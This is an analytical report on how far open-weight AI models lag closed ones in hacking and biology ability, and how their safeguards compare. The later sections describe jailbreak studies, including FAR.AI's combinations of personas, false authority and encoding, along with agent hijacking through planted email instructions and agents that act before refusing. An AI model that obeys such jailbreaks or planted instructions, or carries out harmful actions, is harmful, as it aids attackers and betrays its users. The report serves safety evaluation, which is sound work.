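Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cyber benchmarks, because the general ECI includes almost no hacking tests, and re-estimates the difficulty and slope of every benchmark. It then holds those values fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Epoch AI stretches the resulting scale to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the Cyber ECI can't be used to judge whether hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities. The stretching doesn't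 affect the lag in months, because it doesn't change the order in which models reached each score.

There are good reasons to doubt that the lag grew from four months to six or seven between July and October. AISI's July figures already ranged from four months to almost seven, depending on the test. AsiaOne reports that NIST put GLM-5.3, the same model that Barry assessed, only about four months behind leading American systems. Two methods therefore gave results for the same model that differ by as much as the supposed increase.

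GLM-5.3's lag at release also depends on the date from which Epoch AI's six to seven months are counted back, as it did for Kimi K3's general lag. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February 2026, the time of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI had already matched the much weaker GLM-5.2 with those two models, so on this count Epoch AI's tests must be harder on open-weight models than AISI's. Counting back from Epoch AI's publication in October gives mid-March to mid-April, which would make the lag at release around five months, well within AISI's range. Neither count is good evidence that the lag widened.

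A Japanese evaluation shows how much the test set-up alone can change a result. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where a model can score up to 16 points for each flaw. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in the first run, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never sent anything to the grader on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it had written for those tasks earned no points.

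The institute then changed three settings for how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the top level of control on eight flaws and GLM-5.2 on none. The first run alone would have wrongly suggested that open-weight hacking ability had declined.

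The corrected score looks sound because it is close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70 and to CAISI's figure of about 9.8, which counts the best of three attempts at each task. The institute also reports 5.22 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but that score comes from its earlier round of tests, before the institute changed the settings for the GLM models. The lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore less certain than the improvement over GLM-5.2.

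Errors can also make an open-weight model look better than it is. AsiaOne reports that in some of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after being told not to. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and the Japanese institute warns that models may have seen published fixes or exploits for those flaws during training. This could shorten the measured lag, because a newer open-weight model's training data may include more of this material than that of the older closed model it is compared with.

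Another estimate of the lag uses the length of tasks instead of scores. It comes from a study that Jack Clark summarized in the newsletter *Import AI*, reposted by 4o4-ai. Ten security professionals helped to estimate how long hacking tasks take a human expert. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an earlier model than GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

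| Source | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | more than 7 months |
| 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | length of task in human time | 5.7 months |
| NIST, in AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | NIST's cyber assessment | about 4 months |
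| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 months |

CAISI separately assessed GLM-5.2 and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Overall, the estimated lags for GLM-5.3 are no longer than those for GLM-5.2, so the cyber lag most likely stayed roughly level between June and October.

It is harder to say whether the cyber lag is longer than the general lag. Epoch AI's average for the general lag is four months, but it rises to six under a stricter rule for catching up, which is close to the cyber figure. A high general score also doesn't guarantee equal skill at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after Epoch AI's cyber estimate, leads open-weight models on general ability, but Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from the model's training data.

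### Why long attacks may spread more slowly

Two models that score almost the same on single steps can differ widely in how often they complete a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps in a row and a model cannot recover from a failed step. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete the attack in 52% of runs, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will complete it in only 19%.

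Real models can try again after a mistake, so noticing and repairing failures is a separate skill. GLM-5.2 seems to have lacked it. In Irregular's tests, it often finished the initial scouting of a target or an early stage of the break-in, but solved none of the challenges. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable over long attacks, because it kept track of what it had already gained and recovered from approaches that failed. Kimi K3 made progress on a harder set of tasks but produced no verified solution.

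Training methods probably contribute as well. A developer can train a model on thousands of short exercises that a computer marks within minutes, but an attack that runs for hours gives far fewer results to learn from. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may also copy short answers more easily than judgement over a long series of decisions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits.

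The gap also varies among the short tasks. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. An attacker needs both skills, and usually more. Lambert gives the example of a Firefox exploit that works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

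AISI is cautious about explaining why models stall on its ranges. A model may stop at step 11 because it lacks a skill that step requires, or because it cannot sustain a plan for that long. The difference matters for forecasting because a missing skill can arrive with the next model, as top-level exploits did between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whereas a general weakness at long tasks might take longer to fix. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 in June and Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July, which suggests that the lag on long attacks can also shrink quickly.

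### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking. The cyber estimates above come from several organisations and cover at least four open-weight models. The most direct comparison for biology comes from one nonprofit, SaferAI, which tested one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and put it a few months behind closed models, according to The Next Web.

The biology results from OpenAI, Dombrowski and colleagues, and NIST do not measure the lag either. The first two compare open-weight models with one another, and NIST's result is about GLM-5.2's safeguards, not its ability.

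General science tests give only a rough indication of the lag in biology. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, which includes biology questions, but scores near the maximum could easily hide a larger lag. The test also measures textbook understanding, which is only part of what someone would need to do dangerous work in a laboratory.

A model's skill at biology is harder to measure than its skill at hacking. A grader can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see within seconds whether it works. Advice about laboratory work can't be checked as quickly and safely, so testers mostly rely on written questions or on slow, expensive studies with people.

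Closed models' safeguards also make the lag harder to measure. If a closed model refuses a question, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered correctly, and counting refusals as failures would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. For their hacking tests, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which an outsider using the public service cannot do. A reliable estimate of the biology lag would require the same access, along with a fixed set of private questions given to several generations of both kinds of model.

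The cyber figures cannot be used to estimate the lag in biology. AISI says its results support no inferences about other capabilities, and the lag in biology could plausibly be shorter or longer. Open-weight developers may catch up faster where the necessary knowledge is in published papers that anyone can train on, and more slowly where progress depends on expert feedback, which is expensive and cannot be automated. A plan that assumes four to seven months to prepare for biological risks therefore relies on a figure from cyber.

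## Why do open-weight models stay behind, and will they catch up?

Open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leading closed ones, yet they stay within a few months of them. They do this mostly by copying what closed developers have shown to work, which takes far fewer resources than discovering it. But open-weight developers can't start copying an advance until they have seen it, and closed developers keep making new ones.

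### Why following is cheap

Developers publish some of their methods, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes Chinese developers as openly building on one another's ideas, while American developers mostly learn each other's secrets through private conversation. Lambert, who has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks this openness helps good methods spread faster in China. Secrecy delays competitors only for a limited time, as in the cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

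The computing power needed to reach a given score also falls over time, as methods and data improve. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. For a developer with less computing power, this turns a shortage into a delay. If the leader has r times as much computing power, and the amount needed for a given score falls by a factor of f each year, then:

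delay in years = log(r) / log(f)

If the computing requirement fell to a third each year, a developer with a third of the leader's computing power would be one year behind, and one with a tenth would be about two years behind. A four-month lag would mean that the leader had only 1.4 times as much computing power as the developer behind it.

Lambert says the top American developers have vastly more resources than that, and finds it surprising that their lead hasn't grown. Followers must therefore be getting help from something besides the passage of time, or closed developers must be using much of their computing power to serve customers and do other work besides training their best model, and probably both are true.

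Open-weight developers get some help from the market for training tasks. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), a few American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies behind them, often Chinese, buy the environments later at a steep discount.

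Competition gives open-weight developers a reason to release strong models quickly. Only the most successful open-weight models get much use, and many companies never replace a model once it works well enough. Appearing close behind the frontier also helps Chinese developers raise money, which encourages them to release quickly and to focus on well-known benchmarks, where the lag is shorter than on private tests.

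### How much distillation explains

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many prompts, such as programming tasks, and saves the answers. The developer filters out bad answers, for example by running the code to check that it works, and trains its own model to produce the rest. The new model learns to imitate the stronger one without anyone writing solutions by hand. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

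In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In July, the Trump administration official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September, American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

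China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims groundless, but also described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). So the two governments agree that distillation is widespread, but disagree about what these companies did and whether it was wrong.

Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service, but outsiders have a harder time checking who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. Working out how much of any model's ability came from those answers is harder still. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector.

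If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, more than 500 times as much. Distillation on this scale couldn't supply most of a model's general knowledge, though even a small volume of good examples can help a lot when a developer is teaching a model to write code or use tools. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 became public, so it could have used any answers from Fable 5 only in the last stages of K3's training.

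Anthropic says distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. In February 2026, Lambert thought it probably explained a large part of how open-weight models keep up, but he expected it to matter less as developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mainly from its own attempts. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, went further, predicting that changes such as new regulation of distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models and Lambert campaigns for open ones, so both have a stake in the question.

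Defences against distillation now offer a better test of how much distillation matters. Lambert and Brand link to posts on these defences that Anthropic published in October 2026 and OpenAI published in November. If the defences work and distillation matters as much as Anthropic says, open-weight models trained from now on should fall further behind.

Even unlimited distillation would not bring the lag to zero, because a developer can't distil a model it has no access to. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the allegations are true, open-weight developers are largely relying on exploration that closed developers paid for. They would have to pay for much more of it themselves if they reached the frontier.

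### What closed developers keep to themselves

Closed developers' most obvious advantage is still computing power. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis and worked on its study of the lag, thinks Moonshot's staff are about as skilled as those at the American labs but that the company is far behind in computing power and deployment. Lambert reports that companies hosting open-weight models also struggle to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity.

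Closed developers get feedback from their users that money can't easily replace. When a programmer gives a task to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the company may learn whether the result worked and whether the programmer kept it. Interconnects predicts that this kind of feedback will be the first technical area in which closed developers can clearly dominate. Open-weight developers learn from customers who use their paid services, but they get no feedback from those who run the weights on their own machines, as a hospital or law firm might do for privacy.

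The work is also moving towards areas with less public data. Anyone can train on the huge amount of code on GitHub, but accounting, law and healthcare have no equivalent. To build good training tasks in these fields, a developer needs experts and access to specialised software. This is Lambert's main reason for expecting open-weight models to struggle in them.

Closed developers can also use their newest models before anyone else. Raschka notes that these developers may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. If that model speeds up research, the developer's lead can grow while the model is still secret. Suppose a company has a model that makes its research 50% faster, six months before its rivals have anything similar. In those six months, the company makes nine months' worth of progress and its rivals make six, so its lead grows by three months.

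The published lags show little sign of this so far. Lambert says that Anthropic and OpenAI now focus mostly on large customers and internal uses such as automating AI research, and much less on public benchmarks. Public scores might therefore be slow to show a growing lead.

### Who still releases their best weights

The lag depends on what developers choose to release as well as what they can build. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was close to the closed frontier in July 2024. Meta later kept its Muse Spark model closed, then published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. That version has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

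Meta did not release the weights of its best model. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged Muse Spark Open falls short of Muse Wonder, which Meta had launched three days earlier. In a podcast later that month, Lambert placed Muse Wonder just ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Publishing Muse Wonder's weights instead might have advanced the open-weight frontier. The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) was accurate for about three weeks, until the American company Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small.

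Other developers delay releasing their weights or attach conditions to them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. Brand says more developers now withhold weights for a few weeks, and that many have switched from permissive licences to ones that require large commercial users to share revenue.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has such a licence, but it also shows why a large American company might give weights away. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reports that Amazon explained the release by saying customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. Amazon also designed Ergo together with its own chips, and it earns money from renting out computers whether or not it charges for the model.

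American companies had been returning to open weights for more than a year by then. State of AI points to OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025 and to the $2 billion that Reflection AI raised two months later to build an American rival to DeepSeek. Nvidia has its own reason to help, since it would rather sell chips to many model developers than depend on a few that might design their own chips. Lambert expects some of Nvidia's funding for open models to end after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Even so, Nvidia has announced another open model for early 2027.

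These releases make the supply of open-weight models less dependent on a few Chinese companies, but they haven't reduced the overall lag, because Ergo is behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on general indexes. Amazon (2026) compared it with other models on public benchmarks and on private tasks from Amazon's own businesses:

| Test | Tasks | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
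| DeepSWE (software) | public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| AI SWE (software) | private | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

Amazon might have built Ergo with tasks like those in its private tests in mind, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on those tests is weak evidence. Amazon also has a reason to make Fable look good, because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude models through its cloud service, although a large lead for Fable makes Ergo look worse. On DeepSWE, the open-weight models have caught up. On the longest tasks, Fable scores more than three times as high as Ergo, but Ergo still beats GPT-5.5, a leading closed model from April. The lag on those tasks is therefore probably no more than about seven months, despite the 52-point gap. Closed models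 improved a great deal in that time, and it is too early to know how fast open-weight models will follow.

### Convergence, a steady lag or a widening lead

Cloutier and colleagues make the best quantitative case for convergence. They find that the time open-weight models need to match the first closed model of an era halves with each era. If the pattern held, an open-weight model would match the next era's first closed model in about 2.4 months, down from 4.8. Repeated halving would never bring the lag to zero, but a lag of a few weeks would hardly matter to most users. However, the paper's outlook for closed developers is less pessimistic than the trend suggests.

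Axios reported in June that Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, expected the company to have an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. Moonshot reached that goal first, when its Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index in November. By December, Anthropic had moved on to the stronger Fable 5.2.

In February, Lambert called this sequence "perpetual catch-up", in which open-weight models keep reaching old targets while closed developers set new ones. Lambert considered a lag of six to nine months by far the most likely outcome. That estimate looks too long compared with the lag on general indexes, including Epoch AI's average of four months, but it is close to the eight to ten months that *How far behind are open models?* found on private benchmarks.

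A few months later, Lambert expected American closed developers to "clearly draw ahead" because of user feedback, the move into specialised work, and money. Lambert's *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* adds that closed developers gain a great deal from designing the model, its surrounding software and the servers together, whereas an open-weight model has to work on many different systems. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to have funding trouble first, perhaps from late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If so, the lags measured up to December 2026 would not yet show those effects.

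These expectations may each be right about different tasks. Lambert thinks open-weight models can stay close in coding, and Amazon's results fit that. If closed models extend their lead only on long or specialised work, the average lag could stay almost unchanged for some time.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

The clearest forecast whose date has arrived is *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line fitted to the lag reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after Dborin wrote.

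Open-weight models came close on this index. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, two points more than Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the model fourth.

Within days, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version that gives more weight to science and professional work, and eight closed models ranked above Kimi on it. In early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of that difference comes from the new tests, and some of the rest may come from new closed models. The forecast was also wrong on the old version, where Opus 5.5 was ahead.

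Dborin had already found the main weakness by repeating the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag was flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement on the main index came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately. Coding could not keep reducing the lag on the main index at the same rate, because the coding lag could fall by at most two more months.

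A straight line also doesn't account for how the lag arises. Extending it past 3 December would put open-weight models increasingly far ahead of closed ones, even though they would then have nobody to copy. Dborin treated the date partly as a joke and openly doubted it. The flat line from the 18 benchmarks was the better forecast. The lag it predicted was somewhat longer than the three months Raschka measured on 3 December, but much closer to that figure than zero was.

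### How to tell the three apart

The next useful measurement is how long open-weight models take to match Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 on the Progress Index. They took 148 days after release to match Fable 5. If they are catching up, the lag for Fable 5.2 should be clearly shorter, perhaps half as long, at about 75 days. Another lag of about five months would suggest that the gap is steady, and eight months or more would suggest that it is widening.

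One result won't settle it, because a single early or late release could shift the wait by weeks. Three or four similar results in a row would be much better evidence, especially if private tests of long tasks showed the same pattern, since developers can't prepare for their exact questions. If the public index changes its tests, the older models need to be rerun on the new ones, or the comparison will be useless.

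The count could still fail to show a widening lead if closed developers start waiting longer to release their best models. Open-weight models might then match each public release within five months while falling further behind the models that closed developers use internally. To rule that out, outsiders would need to know when each closed model was first used inside its company, as they do for Claude Mythos Preview.

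## How do the safeguards of open-weight and closed models compare at release?

In most direct comparisons from 2026, the best closed models refused dangerous requests more reliably than the leading open-weight models. But closed models vary so much that the size of the gap at release depends heavily on whose models one compares. In July 2026, a research nonprofit found reliable jailbreaks for two well-known closed models at a cost of less than $300 each, and a security company scored two open-weight models higher than GPT-5.5.

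### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it didn't

Evaluators usually measure either what a model can do or what it refuses to do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both for one open-weight model. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability. Z.ai had made a stronger claim, placing the model's coding roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

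To test safeguards against hacking, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with tasks such as developing exploits and evading common defences. Every request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. CAISI gave each model the requests plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It scored detail separately from compliance, because a jailbroken model can comply and still produce little of use. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

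CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten browser-exploit tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 messages for each. None of these tasks mentions a bad purpose. CAISI counted how many messages each model got through before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards apparently depend more on the user's stated intent than on the request itself, and an attacker can leave that intent unstated.

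GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer still counted against the safeguards.

GLM-5.2 did best at resisting agent hijacking, which is an attack on the user. An AI agent is hijacked when it obeys instructions that someone else planted in material it reads, such as an email telling it to forward confidential files. CAISI planted attacks in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on each model in earlier trials. None of the planted attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

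CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This comparison covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence than the result on public attacks. Both results matter to companies that want an agent to handle their email, but they are irrelevant when the model's owner has bad intentions, because the owner can give it orders directly.

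### Bare weights against a finished service

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding any filters. It tested the American models through cloud services, with the same filters the public gets. The safeguard results therefore compare Chinese models protected only by their training with American models protected by both training and filters.

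To predict what an attacker will do, it is right to compare closed models as their developers serve them with open-weight models run without filters, because anyone running a private copy can leave the filters off. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces the company's new Safety Index, uses this comparison. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate how a motivated person could use each one.

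The results are a less reliable guide to what customers of Z.ai's own service experience, because Z.ai can add filters to it. CAISI warns that tests run through that service might give different results. The difference could be large, as it was with DeepSeek's filter for R1.

The results also don't show whether Z.ai is worse than Anthropic or OpenAI at training a model to refuse. When Claude Opus 4.8 declines a biology question, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate classifier that blocks the question. To find out how much each contributes, CAISI would have to ask closed models the same questions with the classifiers switched off. It had such versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but used them only to measure ability.

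CAISI tested every model with its trained-in refusals intact. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can remove those refusals.

### Why SaferAI saw no refusals

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and biology tasks, whereas CAISI found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests. The results probably differ because the kinds of task differed. The Next Web describes SaferAI's tasks as offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. The hacking tasks sound much more like CAISI's exploit tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused, than like CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests.

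The biology results are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, so it must have declined some of them. SaferAI may have asked milder questions, or more technical ones with no hint of harm. Small differences in wording can greatly change a model's responses if it reacts mainly to stated intentions.

Claude Opus 4.7's refusals stopped SaferAI from finishing its hacking benchmark on the model. The refusals are good evidence that the model's safeguards work, but they left SaferAI without a hacking score to compare with GLM-5.2's.

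SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". This could be true of exploits. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, and that GPT-5.5 earned 41% without its outer safeguards. GLM-5.2's users have access to all of its measured ability. If the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 block more than about half of such work, an attacker gets more out of GLM-5.2, even though it is a much weaker model. This comparison roughly follows Dombrowski and colleagues' proposal to multiply ability by compliance. It ignores jailbreaks, which would let attackers recover some of GPT-5.5's blocked ability.

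Anthropic reports a still wider gap for the next model in the series. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, so either GLM-5.3 has weaker protections than its predecessor or Anthropic chose more effective attacks. Unlike Anthropic, CAISI has no competing product, so its more mixed verdict on GLM-5.2 is safer to generalise from.

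### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared four closed models under identical conditions in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team started with 67 basic jailbreak techniques, such as inventing a persona, claiming false authority or encoding the request. They generated 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced attacker on the team put together another 500 by hand.

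Timm and colleagues tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 each in biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and hacking. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they first tested each one on 8 requests per field. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tested it on 24 new ones in that field. They then tested the combinations that passed this second round on all 72. They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

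| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one field. The true numbers could be higher. A reply counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed, and a hand check of 600 replies found that the graders had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes.

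The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's shorter account of the work. It is a statistical lower bound, because no attempt succeeded and so there is no average cost per success to calculate. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The dollar figures also apply only to someone who uses FAR.AI's tools and searches at random.

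Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against a large set of fixed attacks, but Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often more powerful. A patient specialist might therefore still get through. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that researchers at the UK institute had so far broken the safeguards of every frontier model they tested.

Ordinary safety benchmarks can hide differences of this size. *A Safety Report*, from researchers at Fudan University and three other institutions, gave GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 88.1% on standard tests. That 3.5-point gap would not lead a reader to expect the next version of Gemini to break hundreds of times while the newer GPT model never did.

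FAR.AI argues that developers with weak safeguards could fix them quickly, because every successful attack was of a known type that other companies already defend against. It recommends several layers of defence, including filters on requests and answers and monitoring of a model's reasoning or internal signals.

FAR.AI did not rank any open-weight models, so its leaderboard cannot measure the release gap directly. It does show that being closed guarantees very little about a model's safeguards. A person whom Claude refuses can try Grok, which in July 2026 would have been cheaper than renting the hardware to run a large open-weight model for long. xAI and Google can still patch their services, and Timm and colleagues sent both companies the full transcripts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 6.2% chance that a single biological jailbreak attempt succeeds against Google's newer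 Gemini 4 Neon.

### Openness, developer or country

CAISI and SaferAI compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. Their results fit three explanations equally well: open weights make safeguards worse, Chinese companies invest less in safeguards, or these particular developers invest less in them. Comparisons that include American open-weight models and closed models with weak safeguards can help separate the three.

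F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, scores models on how well they resist attack, with higher scores for better protection. The scores below come from F5 Labs (2026) and from F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), both for July:

| Model | Weights | Developer's country | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | United States | 93.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | United States | 83.68 |
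| Qwen3.5-397B | open | China | 81.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | United States | 78.47 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | China | 46.58 |
| Grok 4.3 | closed | United States | 16.25 |

Neither a model's country nor its openness predicts much about its score in this table. The best and worst models are both American and closed, while Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2, which are both Chinese and open, are almost 35 points apart. F5 sells security products, and its scores don't always match FAR.AI's findings. GPT-5.5 scores below two open-weight models in the table, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for it. F5 and FAR.AI agree that Grok is weak, since FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

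Open-weight models varied widely in how often they carried out harmful requests in a December 2026 test. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the evaluation company Arena selected 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. The requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents without an internet connection. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 8.4%. The rate for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, was 44.2%. The gap between the two Chinese models was almost 36 points, compared with less than 5 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling 2 Small.

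In Arena's data, the average share of requests that a model carried out at least once rose to 28.8% over five attempts, and to 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. If every attempt were an independent draw with a 44.2% chance of success, M3.1 Flash would have carried out about 95% of the requests at least once. The model must therefore refuse some requests consistently, and repeated asking works mainly on borderline ones. Someone who runs the model privately can keep asking without risking a ban.

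Models went on to comply in 26.9% of the runs they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% of those they began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. A written refusal is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe unless the tester also checks what the agent did before refusing.

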